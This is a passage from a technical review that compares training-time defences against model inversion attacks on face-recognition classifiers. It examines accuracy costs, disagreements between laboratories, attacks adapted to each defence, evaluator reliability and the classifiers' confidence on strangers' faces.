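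Each ratio also applies to only one strength of the defence. In *CALoR*, Yu, Qiu and colleagues (2024) trained ResNet-152 classifiers with narrow last layers of different widths on FaceScrub and attacked them using IF-GMI. The undefended model had a test accuracy of 98.5% and an attack accuracy of 99.2%.

| Width of the narrow layer | Test accuracy | Attack accuracy | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 97.7 | 93.0 | 8 |
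| 50 | 96.6 | 64.8 | 18 |
| 35 | 95.5 | 39.2 | 20 |
| 20 | 92.8 | 18.6 | 14 |

The same defence's ratio ranges from 8 to 20, depending on how strong the developer makes the defence. Weak versions look inefficient because they barely hinder the attack, and very strong versions because they start to reduce recognition accuracy. A comparison using one ratio per defence therefore reflects the settings as much as the methods.

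Finally, the ratio's numerator comes from PPA with standard settings, but attacks adapted to a defence often recover far more.

### Why CelebA costs more

With ResNet-152, all eight defences in the comparison by Zhang and colleagues lost more accuracy on CelebA than on FaceScrub. The difference was small for negative label smoothing (4.2 points on FaceScrub, 4.9 on CelebA) and Trap-MID (3.3 and 4.5), but much larger for LoFt (1.6 and 16.4).

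DenseNet-121 followed the pattern less closely. BiDO, TL-DMI and LoFt each lost about 5 points of test accuracy on FaceScrub and between 10 and 14 on CelebA. But MIDRE, negative label smoothing and Trap-MID lost less on CelebA than on FaceScrub (5.2 points against 7.5, 2.0 against 3.7, and 2.0 against 3.5). Mixup gained 0.6 points on FaceScrub and lost 0.6 on CelebA. It had the lowest attack accuracy on FaceScrub, 17.2%. On CelebA, LoFt had a lower attack accuracy than Mixup under PPA, 21.4% against 27.2%, but lost 14 points of test accuracy.

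Smith and colleagues compared ResNet-152 with DenseNet-169. The table shows how much each method changed test accuracy, in percentage points, relative to their undefended model with the same architecture. RoLSS-SSF is the milder version of RoLSS, which scales down the skip connections.

| Method | FaceScrub, ResNet-152 | FaceScrub, DenseNet-169 | CelebA, ResNet-152 | CelebA, DenseNet-169 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
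| Mixup | +2.8 | +2.0 | +5.4 | +1.5 |
| AT-AT | −0.2 | −1.4 | −2.6 | −2.0 |
| Negative label smoothing | −3.2 | −2.3 | −4.0 | −3.6 |
| TL-DMI | −5.2 | −2.6 | −3.1 | −6.8 |
| Trap-MID | −1.7 | −2.7 | −3.9 | −14.5 |
| MID | +0.7 | +0.2 | −4.3 | −12.6 |
| MIDRE | −0.2 | −1.8 | −8.9 | −16.0 |
| BiDO | −2.3 | −2.6 | −9.8 | −24.5 |
| RoLSS | −5.7 | −21.5 | −30.8 | −58.1 |
| RoLSS-SSF | −7.4 | −6.1 | −41.7 | −29.9 |

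RoLSS caused the largest accuracy losses. With ResNet-152, it lowered test accuracy from 94.3% to 88.6% on FaceScrub and from 84.5% to 53.7% on CelebA. PPA's attack accuracy against the CelebA model was only 4.6%, but that model misclassified nearly half of the test photographs, so its protection came mainly from failing to learn people's faces.

Removing skip connections probably does not always lower accuracy by as much as 31 points. When Torp and colleagues applied RoLSS to a ResNet-18 on CelebA, test accuracy fell only from 85.9% to 83.0%. Skip connections make deep networks trainable, and the last stage of a ResNet-152 has nine convolutional layers in a row, compared with four in a ResNet-18. The deeper network plausibly failed to train properly without skip connections. The result for RoLSS-SSF also suggests a training failure, because this milder change lowered the ResNet-152's accuracy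 even more than complete removal did.

Defences may reduce accuracy more on CelebA because it has fewer training photographs of each person, about 27 against 64 on FaceScrub. Torp and colleagues also set aside a fifth of the training photographs to monitor progress, which leaves about 22 per person on CelebA. With so few examples of a face, a network depends heavily on its pre-training and on every useful detail in the photographs. Freezing layers, hiding parts of photographs or squeezing features through a narrow layer could then remove something it cannot learn any other way.

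This explanation is plausible but untested. CelebA also has almost twice as many people to tell apart, and its photographs come from a different source and are cropped differently. One could test the idea by training the same defences on FaceScrub with 20, 40 and 60 photographs of each person. Struppek, Hintersdorf and Kersting ran a test with 10 and 40 photographs of each person, but only for negative label smoothing, and they examined protection more than accuracy.

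Some of the gap also arises because a harder task starts with more errors. In the comparison by Zhang and colleagues, the undefended ResNet-152 mislabelled 3.6% of test photographs on FaceScrub and 8.2% on CelebA. Mixup multiplied the number of errors by about 1.5 on both datasets, and BiDO multiplied it by 2.1 on FaceScrub and 2.2 on CelebA, so by this measure neither defence is much more harmful on CelebA. TL-DMI and LoFt still are, because TL-DMI multiplied errors by 2.3 on FaceScrub and LoFt by 1.4, while both multiplied them by about 3 on CelebA.

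### The same defence in different laboratories

The two comparisons have six defences in common, all tested on FaceScrub with ResNet-152 and PPA. Each entry gives test accuracy and then attack accuracy, in per cent.

| Defence | Zhang and colleagues | Smith and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 96.4 / 85.9 | 94.3 / 82.3 |
| Negative label smoothing | 92.2 / 16.0 | 91.1 / 10.5 |
| TL-DMI | 91.7 / 25.9 | 89.1 / 15.1 |
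| MIDRE | 90.6 / 23.3 | 94.1 / 45.6 |
| BiDO | 92.5 / 49.4 | 92.0 / 75.4 |
| Trap-MID | 93.1 / 70.4 | 92.6 / 40.1 |
| Mixup | 94.6 / 10.9 | 97.1 / 48.8 |

The groups agree fairly well on negative label smoothing and TL-DMI, but hardly at all on the other four. Mixup is the strongest defence in one column and the second weakest in the other. Trap-MID removes 5 points of attack accuracy for each point of test accuracy lost in the first column and 25 in the second. MIDRE's ratio rises from 11 to over 180 because Smith and colleagues measured a test accuracy loss of only 0.2 points.

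Differences in Mixup strength explain much of the disagreement between these results. Zhang and colleagues used a strength of 2.5 and lost 1.75 points of test accuracy. Smith and colleagues used 0.4, which blends the photographs far less, and gained 2.8 points, but their version hindered PPA much less. Both results can be right because the training regimes were quite different.

MIDRE probably differs for the same reason. Smith and colleagues erased up to 40% of each photograph and measured an attack accuracy of 45.6%. Tran and colleagues reported a similar 42.4% at that setting, and 16.0% when they erased up to 80%. The result in the other column, 23.3% with a larger loss of accuracy, suggests heavier erasing. Zhang and colleagues say only that they took the settings for all the older defences from the original papers.

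When a paper recommends several settings, a comparison has to choose among them. Liu and Chen recommend one pair of settings for Trap-MID at high resolution and another at low resolution. Torp and colleagues tried both, and Smith and colleagues kept whichever leaked less on each dataset. On CelebA with ResNet-152, the high-resolution pair gave a test accuracy of 84.8% and an attack accuracy of 33.0%, and the low-resolution pair gave 80.6% and 9.2%. Choosing the more private version for each dataset shows Trap-MID at its best against PPA, which could explain part of the gap between 40.1% and 70.4% on FaceScrub.

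TL-DMI is just as sensitive. When Torp and colleagues froze six layers of a ResNet-152 on CelebA, test accuracy was 68.8% and attack accuracy was 8.0%. When they froze five, the figures were 81.4% and 28.1%. Their undefended model had a test accuracy of 83.8%, so freezing the sixth layer increased the loss in test accuracy from 2.4 points to 15.

The disagreement over BiDO is harder to explain. Torp and colleagues measured an attack accuracy of 78.0%, close to the 75.4% in the second column, but the two results aren't independent. Both papers come from the same group at Dartmouth College, and the later one used BiDO models from the earlier one. The group used BiDO's published weights. Zhang and colleagues also trained eight versions of BiDO with similar test accuracy, and the attack succeeded less often against the versions that were more confident about strangers' faces (correlation −0.96).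 Models that recognise people equally well can therefore leak quite different amounts of information, so two groups could easily measure very different attack accuracies.

A third group, Yu and colleagues, found that BiDO lowered IF-GMI's attack accuracy by 6.6 points, from 85.8% to 79.2%, on a ResNet-152 pre-trained on ImageNet. Torp and colleagues measured a drop of 5 points with the same attack. These results don't show how well BiDO would resist PPA, but they suggest that it is a weak defence on this network and that the 36-point reduction in the table at the start of this section is the outlier.

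Chance accounts for less of these gaps. Smith and colleagues attacked 100 people per model. If all the reconstructions of one person succeed or fail together, an attack accuracy near 50% could be off by about ten points either way. An error of that size is too small to produce the 26-point gap for BiDO or the 30-point gap for Trap-MID, but it could easily produce the smaller gaps for negative label smoothing and TL-DMI. Torp and colleagues attacked only 75 people for CelebA, so the margin of error is slightly wider.

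### Undefended baselines

The accuracy lost to a defence also depends on how accurate the undefended model is. On CelebA, the undefended ResNet-152 scored 91.8% for Zhang and colleagues and 84.5% for Smith and colleagues. This 7.3-point gap is larger than the loss from any of Mixup, Trap-MID, negative label smoothing or BiDO+ in Zhang and colleagues' results. The two groups cropped the photographs differently, and the Dartmouth group's extra validation set left fewer photographs for training.

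Subtracting the baseline can work quite well for a defence that only constrains the network. BiDO's test accuracy on CelebA was 81.8% in one laboratory and 74.7% in the other, but the loss was about 10 points in both. Subtraction works badly for methods that also compensate for too little data. In the comparison by Smith and colleagues, Mixup raised accuracy on CelebA by 5.4 points to 89.9%, but the other group's undefended model reached 91.8%. A weak baseline leaves room for improvement that a better-trained model might not have, so a defence can appear not to reduce accuracy.

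AT-AT shows how tuning affects a defended model's accuracy. In the table by Smith and colleagues, AT-AT with the settings Torp and colleagues chose lowers accuracy by 0.2 points on FaceScrub and 2.6 on CelebA with ResNet-152. When Zhang and colleagues trained it, accuracy fell by 4.3 and 7.5 points.

### Networks that already know faces

Nearly all of these classifiers start from weights trained on ImageNet, but a company building a face recogniser would more likely start from a network trained on faces. Yu and colleagues tested how much this matters by pre-training a ResNet-152 on either ImageNet or MS-Celeb-1M, a very large collection of celebrity photographs, and then training it on FaceScrub. They adjusted the defences to have nearly the same test accuracy, which removes much of the need for a ratio, and used IF-GMI as the attack.

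| Defence | ImageNet: test | ImageNet: attack | MS-Celeb-1M: test | MS-Celeb-1M: attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 92.2 | 85.8 | 98.5 | 99.2 |
| MID | 88.2 | 81.2 | 96.8 | 99.8 |
| BiDO | 88.6 | 79.2 | 96.3 | 98.4 |
| Negative label smoothing | 88.8 | 29.6 | 96.4 | 99.0 |
| TL-DMI | 88.4 | 64.6 | 96.6 | 100.0 |
| CALoR | 89.4 | 28.2 | 96.8 | 60.8 |

Pre-training on faces raised the accuracy of every model and removed the protection of every defence except CALoR. With negative label smoothing, attack accuracy rose from 29.6% to 99.0%. Results were similar on CelebA, where the undefended model reached 96.3% accuracy and the defences lowered it by only 1.6 to 2.7 points. Attack accuracy there stayed above 92% for every defence except CALoR, at 62.8%. Defending a model on CelebA therefore need not lower its accuracy much, but the defences that achieved this in this experiment gave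 little protection.

Yu and colleagues suggest that a network pre-trained on faces needs to change very little to learn the private ones, which leaves little learning for a training-time defence to influence. This explanation fits TL-DMI particularly well, because its frozen layers are supposed to contain no useful information about faces, but after pre-training on MS-Celeb-1M they contain a great deal.

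These results call for caution because MS-Celeb-1M, FaceScrub and CelebA are all collections of celebrities, so some of the same people probably appear in the pre-training and the private data. An attack might then recover a face that the network learned from public photographs. The defences also ran at different strengths in the two halves of the table. Negative label smoothing used a factor of −0.02 after ImageNet pre-training and −0.01 after MS-Celeb-1M pre-training, and the weaker factor would protect less whatever the pre-training data. Each figure comes from only 500 reconstructions of 100 people.

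Transformers, which process an image as a sequence of patches, gave mixed results in the same paper. With a Swin-v2 trained on FaceScrub, all five defences stayed within half a point of the undefended model's test accuracy of 97.8%, and MID cut IF-GMI's success from 45.6% to 18.0%. With a ViT-B/16 trained on CelebA, MID lowered test accuracy by 2.7 points and raised IF-GMI's success from 84.6% to 93.8%. The two experiments differ in both network and dataset, so it is impossible to say which reversed the effect.

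### What a fair comparison needs

The most useful change would be to report a curve for each defence instead of a single result. Researchers would train models with each defence at several strengths, plot attack accuracy against test accuracy, and include undefended models stopped at several points in training. They could then compare the leakage of two defences at the same test accuracy, and would not mistake a weak setting for a weak method. The undefended models would need as much tuning as the defended ones for the comparison to be fair.

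Zhang and colleagues chose Mixup's strength on FaceScrub with ResNet-152, but ran the other seven defences at settings that their inventors had often picked for other networks. This favours Mixup in that test. It is less of a concern in the other tests, because the strength stayed at 2.5 and Mixup still had the lowest attack accuracy in seven of the eight combinations of dataset, network and attack.

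The comparison should also use the same data split, the same targeted people and the same evaluator for every model, and repeat the training with different random seeds. Sharing trained weights would help most with disagreements like the one over BiDO, because the two groups could attack each other's models and quickly learn whether the difference comes from the training or the attack.

Even a perfect comparison of this kind would measure only how well a model picks a name from a fixed list. Verification, the task of deciding whether two photographs show the same person, has its own standard tests, including Labeled Faces in the Wild (LFW), which consists of pairs of photographs, and IJB-C, a harder benchmark that includes video frames and poor-quality images. Zhang et al., Smith et al. and Yu et al. report no results on either, so their comparisons don't show how much these defences reduce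 verification accuracy.

The ranking might well change for verification, which compares feature vectors and so works best when photographs of one person lie close together and those of different people lie far apart. Zhang and colleagues found that the average distance between different people was 4.8 times the distance within one person for the undefended ResNet-152, and only about 1.9 times for Mixup. Mixup lost the least test accuracy in three of their four combinations of dataset and network, and only slightly more than LoFt in the fourth, but these distances suggest that it could lose much more accuracy on a phone that has to recognise its owner.

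## Stress tests: attacks adapted to the defence, and a second evaluator

In the comparisons so far, every model was attacked using published settings that were not adapted to its defence. An attacker who holds the weights can change those settings. Smith and colleagues measured the effect of doing so, and also scored the same reconstructions using a second evaluator. Most defended models leaked far more under a changed attack, and for some models the choice of evaluator affected the score as much as the defence did.

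### Changing the attack and nothing else

The test covered 13 kinds of model: undefended classifiers, eight defences, AT-AT, Mixup at a strength of 0.4, and adversarial training at two strengths. With two architectures and two datasets, this gave 52 models. Smith and colleagues attacked each one with standard PPA and two variants, both of which take larger steps and each of which uses a different loss in place of PPA's. All three attacks used the same target models and generator.

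The changes address two ways a defence can stall an attack. The search may get stuck where no small change to the latent code lowers the loss, and a larger step can free it. Or the gradient may shrink as the model becomes confident, and a loss that stays steep reduces this problem.

The table gives attack accuracy in per cent for ResNet-152. "Adapted" is the highest of the three results, so it cannot be lower than the standard one.

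| Model | FaceScrub, standard | FaceScrub, adapted | CelebA, standard | CelebA, adapted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 82.3 | 96.9 | 45.9 | 69.5 |
| MID | 39.1 | 59.0 | 47.4 | 78.1 |
| BiDO | 75.4 | 87.6 | 36.2 | 52.1 |
| TL-DMI | 15.1 | 45.9 | 28.1 | 51.3 |
| RoLSS | 47.4 | 63.1 | 4.6 | 7.2 |
| RoLSS-SSF | 34.3 | 49.2 | 3.9 | 4.5 |
| MIDRE | 45.6 | 70.4 | 16.7 | 25.8 |
| Trap-MID | 40.1 | 87.3 | 9.2 | 30.2 |
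| Negative label smoothing | 10.5 | 69.2 | 34.0 | 35.9 |
| AT-AT | 5.8 | 5.8 | 4.9 | 5.5 |
| Mixup (0.4) | 48.8 | 90.6 | 25.6 | 66.8 |
| Adversarial training, weaker | 67.6 | 84.2 | 41.5 | 56.9 |
| Adversarial training, stronger | 43.0 | 63.2 | 26.6 | 36.4 |

Leakage under negative label smoothing rose most on FaceScrub, where it increased more than sixfold. The intended person was among the evaluator's top five predictions for 94.5% of the adapted reconstructions. The likeness also improved on a measure that does not involve the evaluator. The reconstructions' average FaceNet distance to the nearest private photograph fell from 1.22 to 0.80, about the same as standard PPA achieves against the undefended model.

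The paper that introduced negative smoothing had tested a new loss and a larger step separately, and neither got attack accuracy above 24%. Combining the two changes reached 47% with one of the new losses and 69% with the other. Against BiDO, the loss that reached 69% raised attack accuracy to 87.6%, while the other lowered it to 57.5%.

The undefended model also leaked more under the adapted attack, so a defence's benefit is the gap between the defended and undefended models under that attack. For Trap-MID, the gap shrank from 42 points to 10, leaving about 6 points for each point of test accuracy lost. Stopping an undefended model's training early does as well against standard PPA. The gap was still 28 points for negative smoothing and 51 for TL-DMI, or about 9 and 10 points per point of accuracy lost. Smith and colleagues did not attack an early-stopped model, so it is unclear how much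 of these gaps under the adapted attack could be explained by lost accuracy.

MID kept a 38-point gap on the ResNet-152 with no loss of test accuracy, but this did not carry over to a DenseNet-169 trained on FaceScrub. There, adapted attacks reached 85.0% against MID, 83.9% against negative smoothing and 67.4% against TL-DMI, compared with 97.8% against the undefended model.

AT-AT is the only method whose leakage barely changed in any test. Its highest result across both networks and datasets was 10.9%. This could mean that little of the face is recoverable from such a network, or that the two variants don't address what makes it hard to attack. AT-AT makes a classifier extremely sensitive to tiny changes, so its gradient may swing sharply between neighbouring images, which larger steps would not fix. Peng and colleagues recovered much more from a BiDO model by averaging the gradient over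 altered copies of each image, but Smith and colleagues did not try this on AT-AT.

### CelebA and a second attack

On CelebA, adapting the attack raised its accuracy by only 2 points against a ResNet-152 trained with negative smoothing, but by 24 points against the undefended model. The gap between the two models therefore grew from 12 points to 34, which makes the defence look better on CelebA than it did against the original attack.

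That gap was smaller on the DenseNet-169, where negative smoothing ended 6.3 points below the undefended model, at 61.1% against 67.4%. The ResNet-152 result may reflect real protection, or the one enlarged step size and two losses tested may not have included a combination that suits this model. Smith and colleagues used the same step size for every model.

On CelebA, the ResNet-152 trained with MID leaked more under the adapted attack than the undefended one (78.1% against 69.5%), despite its lower test accuracy (80.2% against 84.5%). Under standard PPA, the two had leaked nearly equally.

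The same changes seldom helped IF-GMI. On FaceScrub with ResNet-152, they raised attack accuracy for only three of the 13 models. Accuracy rose from 8.7% to 53.2% for negative smoothing, and by at most 6 points for RoLSS and RoLSS-SSF. Against the undefended model, the two modified versions of IF-GMI reached 90.8% and 78.1%, down from 97.6% for the original. Steps that suit PPA may be too large for the generator features that IF-GMI adjusts.

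The best attack depends on the defence. Standard IF-GMI recovered more than adapted PPA from MIDRE (77.4% against 70.4%) and BiDO (93.5% against 87.6%), while adapted PPA recovered more from TL-DMI, MID, Trap-MID and negative smoothing. A developer who tested only one of the two attacks, even with adapted settings, would have underestimated the leakage of some of these models.

### Mixup at two strengths

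Mixup at 0.4 was among the methods that changed most, and the adapted attack left it only 6 points below the undefended model on FaceScrub. Zhang and colleagues measured 10.9% for Mixup at 2.5, using PPA with its default loss and PPDG, both under the original protocols. No published test appears to have used an adapted attack at that strength, so how Mixup would perform against one is uncertain.

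There is reason to expect the adapted attack to succeed much more often against the Mixup model, because PPA's gradients were unusually small there and fading gradients are one of the problems the adapted attack addresses. But a network trained at 2.5 sees few nearly unblended faces, so it may learn a less distinct picture of each person than one trained at 0.4. For now, the 10.9% figure covers only a standard attack, so it isn't comparable with the adapted figures for other defences.

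### The precedent of hidden gradients

Research on adversarial examples went through a similar correction several years earlier. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) examined nine defences from one leading conference that were presented as protecting a classifier from an attacker with full access. Seven relied on denying the attacker a useful gradient. Some contained a step with no derivative, some added randomness that made each gradient different, and some ran such a long chain of computations that the gradient vanished or exploded.

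None of this made the classifiers robust. Athalye and colleagues replaced the awkward step with a smooth approximation when computing the gradient, averaged the gradient over many random draws, or rewrote the problem in other variables. These techniques broke six of the seven defences completely and the other partially. Adversarial training does not hide the gradient, and a classifier trained that way still labelled 47% of small test pictures correctly under attack.

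The defences against model inversion mostly hide gradients in a less deliberate way. Negative smoothing and Trap-MID keep the network differentiable but train it to produce scores that mislead a standard search. MID is closer to the random defences of 2018 because it makes a hidden layer random. If the finished model keeps that randomness, an attack that averages over many draws might recover more than the 59.0% in the table.

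According to Athalye and colleagues, one warning sign that a defence is hiding its gradient is that an attack without gradients does better than an attack that uses them. Negative smoothing showed this sign in its inventors' own low-resolution trial, where it weakened the gradient-based KED-MI but not BREP-MI, which uses only predicted names.

Smith and colleagues visualised the gradients during standard PPA. The negatively smoothed model's gradients clearly showed the eyes, nose and mouth, although the attack was failing, and their alignment score was 0.216, higher than the undefended model's 0.144. Trap-MID's gradients looked sparse and scored 0.011, far below the chance level of about 0.058, yet the adapted attack reached 87.3% against it. Both results are evidence against using the alignment score to predict leakage. Across 32 models that Smith and colleagues held out from the fit, the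 score predicted almost none of the variation in attack accuracy.

A defence that withstands an adapted attack may still be breakable. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020), Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues broke 13 defences, almost all of which had passed adaptive tests by their inventors. The inventors had often reused an attack that defeated an earlier defence, without working out what attack the new one required. No single strategy broke all 13. Smith and colleagues applied the same two PPA variants to every model, so by this standard theirs is still a fixed test. The low figures that remain, for AT-AT and for negative smoothing on CelebA, are therefore weaker evidence of protection than the high figures are of leakage.

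*Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) reports that adaptive attacks keep breaking newly proposed defences in adversarial-example research, where this problem arose. Adversarial training remains the main exception, but it scales poorly to large models and protects only against the kind of input change used in training.

Aerni, Zhang and Tramèr (2024), in *Evaluations of Machine Learning Privacy Defenses are Misleading*, adapted membership inference attacks to each of five defences and measured leakage for the most exposed records instead of the average. They found about ten times as much leakage as the standard test had shown. Averages can be misleading for faces too. An attack accuracy of 10% could mean that one reconstruction in ten succeeds for every person, or that the attack fully exposes a tenth of the people. The figures in the table are averages over 100 people,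 so they cannot distinguish the two.

The parallel with adversarial examples is incomplete. Anyone can check whether an adversarial example made the attacked model give the wrong answer, but a reconstruction succeeds when it looks like a particular person, which the attacked model's output can't establish.

### One set of faces, two evaluators

*Knowledge-Enriched Distributional Model Inversion Attacks* (2020), which introduced KED-MI, describes the evaluator as a proxy for a human observer. But the usual Inception-v3 evaluator, like any network with ordinary training, can rely on faint patterns that people don't notice. It might therefore accept a reconstruction that doesn't look like the person, or reject one that does.

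Smith and colleagues therefore trained a second Inception-v3 adversarially, which pushes it towards features that survive small changes to the image. They scored the same reconstructions with both networks. The table gives attack accuracy in per cent for ResNet-152 on FaceScrub.

| Model | Standard PPA, ordinary evaluator | Standard PPA, robust evaluator | Adapted PPA, ordinary evaluator | Adapted PPA, robust evaluator |
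|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 82.3 | 46.3 | 96.9 | 76.4 |
| TL-DMI | 15.1 | 13.1 | 45.9 | 33.8 |
| Trap-MID | 40.1 | 23.2 | 87.3 | 65.5 |
| Negative label smoothing | 10.5 | 6.9 | 69.2 | 47.6 |
| Mixup (0.4) | 48.8 | 33.1 | 90.6 | 71.9 |
| AT-AT | 5.8 | 4.2 | 5.8 | 4.2 |
| Adversarial training, stronger | 43.0 | 90.1 | 63.2 | 96.0 |

The rise under the adapted attack appears with both evaluators, but which model leaks more under standard PPA depends on the evaluator. Measured with the ordinary evaluator, the undefended model leaks about twice as much as the adversarially trained one. Measured with the robust evaluator, it leaks about half as much.

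Neither evaluator can show which ranking is right. Each gives its best scores to reconstructions from models trained the way it was, as we would expect if the target and evaluator share features that may or may not be visible to a person. *Model Inversion Attacks Through Target-Specific Conditional Diffusion Models* (2024) had already warned that attack accuracy depends heavily on how similar the target and evaluator are.

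Accuracy on real photographs doesn't settle which evaluator to trust either, because it is weak evidence of reliability on generated faces. The ordinary evaluator correctly identifies 96.9% of held-out FaceScrub photographs and the robust one 93.3%, a gap too small to explain the 36-point drop on the undefended model's reconstructions. FaceNet distances give a ranking between those of the two evaluators. Under standard PPA, reconstructions from the weaker adversarially trained model were closer likenesses than those from the undefended one (0.76 against 0.81), and those from the stronger one were slightly more distant (0.85).

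The drop for undefended models is also specific to FaceScrub. On CelebA, the robust evaluator raised the undefended ResNet-152's score from 45.9% to 51.8% and the stronger adversarially trained model's from 26.6% to 73.4%.

### Comparing evaluators with people

Ho, Koh and colleagues, whose group also developed TL-DMI, compared the ordinary evaluator with human judgement in *Revisiting Model Inversion Evaluation* (2025). They showed each of 300 reconstructions from ten attack set-ups to four people and kept the 215 on which at least three agreed. Of the images that people judged to be failures, the evaluator counted 43.7% as successes.

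They also tried a general-purpose multimodal model, Gemini 2.0, in place of the evaluator. It was given a reconstruction and four real photographs of the intended person and asked whether they showed the same individual. On real FaceScrub photographs, it answered yes for 94% of matching sets and 4% of non-matching ones. On the reconstructions that people had rejected, its error rate was 15.1% in one of the paper's tables and 22.9% in another. Both figures are well below the ordinary evaluator's, but not negligible.

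For PPA against an undefended ResNet-152 on FaceScrub, attack accuracy was 86.8% by the usual measure but 30.3% when the multimodal model judged the results. Ho and colleagues attribute the difference to patterns that fool both the target model and the evaluator. As a control, they gave random people's photographs random FaceScrub names, and the evaluator's prediction matched the assigned name for under 1% of them. For a ResNet-18, its prediction matched the intended identity for 89% of the failed reconstructions.

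The control shows that failed reconstructions are unusual images, but it is weaker evidence that they are adversarial patterns. Unlike a random stranger's photograph, each one has been pulled towards a particular face by an attack, so some may be partial likenesses that the multimodal model judged too strictly.

Rescoring also changes the ranking of defences. The table gives results in per cent for ResNet-101 classifiers trained on FaceScrub and attacked with standard PPA. Two-stage RoLSS first trains the full network, then removes the connections and continues training.

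| Model | Test accuracy | Ordinary evaluator | Multimodal model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 94.9 | 84.7 | 28.7 |
| RoLSS | 93.0 | 43.5 | 19.5 |
| Two-stage RoLSS | 94.2 | 42.5 | 18.4 |
| TL-DMI | 92.5 | 34.2 | 25.1 |
| Negative label smoothing | 92.2 | 16.6 | 10.5 |

TL-DMI beats both versions of RoLSS under the usual evaluator but loses to them under the multimodal model, where it is only 3.6 points better than no defence. Ho and colleagues found about as much variation when they reworded the question to the multimodal model. The usual evaluator missed 57% of the TL-DMI reconstructions that the multimodal model counted as successes, compared with 10% for the undefended model. TL-DMI's apparent protection may therefore come partly from faces that the usual evaluator fails to recognise.

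Smith and colleagues conclude that standard tests understate leakage, which seems to conflict with these results because the two groups examined different errors. A weak attack makes leakage look too low, and a lenient evaluator makes it look too high, so both errors can affect the same published figure. On undefended FaceScrub models, the robust evaluator and the multimodal model both give much lower scores than the ordinary evaluator.

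Other studies with human viewers were narrower. *Prediction Exposes Your Face* (2024) asked 20 people which of two attacks produced the better likeness of each of 50 people, and they chose the paper's own method 74% of the time. This preference doesn't show that viewers would recognise the person in either image. In *Assessing Privacy Risks from Feature Vector Reconstruction Attacks* (2022), 200 participants matched reconstructed faces to real ones with 50% accuracy, against 20% for guessing, but those attacks rebuilt faces from stored embeddings. None of these studies showed people the faces that an adapted attack recovers from a defended classifier.

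## Costs that test accuracy does not show

Test accuracy is measured only on unaltered photographs of people the classifier was trained to recognise. In use, a classifier also receives photographs of strangers and may receive photographs altered to fool it. Some defences make it much worse at handling one or the other. Researchers have proposed each of these effects as a reason why model inversion attacks fail, so the side effects are also clues to how the defences work.

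### Confidence in strangers' faces

Rejecting strangers by their low top probability works only if strangers do get low probabilities. Out-of-distribution confidence measures whether they do. It is the average top probability over faces $x'$ of people outside the training set:

$$\mu_{\mathrm{OOD}}=\mathbb{E}_{x'}\Big[\max_{c}\;y_c(x')\Big]$$

Zhang and colleagues computed it for their ResNet-152 classifiers, using CelebA faces of people who were not in the training data. The last column repeats standard PPA's attack accuracy for comparison.

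| Model | Confidence in strangers, FaceScrub | Confidence in strangers, CelebA | Attack accuracy, FaceScrub (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 0.42 | 0.45 | 85.9 |
| BiDO | 0.60 | 0.62 | 49.4 |
| MIDRE (random erasing) | 0.88 | 0.92 | 23.3 |
| Negative label smoothing | 0.90 | 0.84 | 16.0 |
| LoFt | 0.54 | 0.54 | 25.1 |
| TL-DMI | 0.48 | 0.52 | 25.9 |
| Trap-MID | 0.35 | 0.54 | 70.4 |
| BiDO+ | 0.22 | 0.24 | 52.4 |
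| Mixup | 0.27 | 0.41 | 10.9 |

BiDO, MIDRE and negative label smoothing all raise the classifier's confidence on strangers' faces, and the attack does worse as that confidence rises. Across eight versions of each defence with similar test accuracy, the correlation between this confidence and attack accuracy was −0.96 for BiDO, −0.94 for MIDRE and −0.91 for negative label smoothing.

These correlations cannot show that higher confidence hinders the attack. The eight versions differ in their defence settings, and a stronger setting might raise confidence and hinder the attack through separate mechanisms.

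### Premature saturation

A plausible mechanism is what Zhang and colleagues call premature saturation. An attack starts from random generated faces, which do not belong to anyone the classifier was trained to recognize. If the classifier already gives many such faces a high probability of being the intended person, the attack can push that probability close to 1 without ever producing that person's face.

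Their step-by-step records of attacks fit this account. Against the undefended model, confidence rose gradually as the face came closer to the target person's private photographs. Against the defended models, confidence neared its maximum early, and the gradient faded while the face was still far from those photographs. *Be Careful What You Smooth For* shows the same pattern in two dimensions, where the attack on a negatively smoothed network stopped early and far from the training data.

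The explanation fits attacks that use cross-entropy better than it fits PPA. Suppose the intended person's logit is 15 and the other 529 people's logits are all 1. Softmax gives the intended person a probability of 0.9996, so cross-entropy is almost zero. PPA's Poincaré loss divides each logit by the sum of their absolute values, which is 544. The intended person's normalised score is 0.03, while the target is 0.9999, so high confidence does not by itself minimise PPA's loss. But Zhang and colleagues measured a fading gradient during PPA, so the search must stall for some other reason, perhaps because small changes to the face hardly alter the normalised scores.

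An adapted attack gives some support for the mechanism. The version of PPA that recovered the most from the negatively smoothed FaceScrub classifier used negative label smoothing as the attacker's loss, as Smith and colleagues describe, and the slope of that loss does not shrink at high confidence. But that version also took larger steps, so the loss may not be the only cause of the recovery.

### Changing the confidence without changing the answers

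A better test would change only the classifier's confidence. Zhang and colleagues did this by adjusting the temperature, which leaves the predicted names and test accuracy unchanged.

Softening a defended model's outputs raised attack accuracy from 29% to 84% and top-five attack accuracy from 38% to 99%, while cutting the model's average confidence on strangers' faces from 0.90 to 0.37. Sharpening an undefended model's outputs with a temperature below 1 did the opposite, raising confidence on strangers' faces from 0.38 to 0.94 and lowering attack accuracy from 90% to 56%. This is much better evidence than the correlations, because the weights stayed the same and the effect appeared in both directions.

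How the temperature affects the attack is less clear. It cancels out of PPA's Poincaré loss, so with that loss it can act only through the stages that rank candidate faces by probability. With a high temperature $T$ and $C$ people on the list,

$$y_c\approx\frac{1}{C}\left(1+\frac{o_c-\bar o}{T}\right)$$

where $\bar o$ is the average logit, so PPA would favour faces whose score for the intended person is far above the average. With a low temperature, the ranking depends almost entirely on the closest rival. Rounding adds to the problem. In ordinary 32-bit arithmetic, once the intended person's logit leads all 529 others by about 23, the probability rounds to exactly 1, and PPA cannot tell such faces apart.

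But ranking alone seems too weak to explain the size of the change. In the PPA paper's ablation of its ranking stages, random starting points lowered attack accuracy by about 4 points, and skipping the final selection lowered it by about 13. Sharpening lowered it by 34. Either ranking by the sharpened scores was worse than choosing at random, or the temperature also affected the optimisation steps through some other loss. The test therefore does not establish that a fading gradient stops the attack.

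### Defences that work without false confidence

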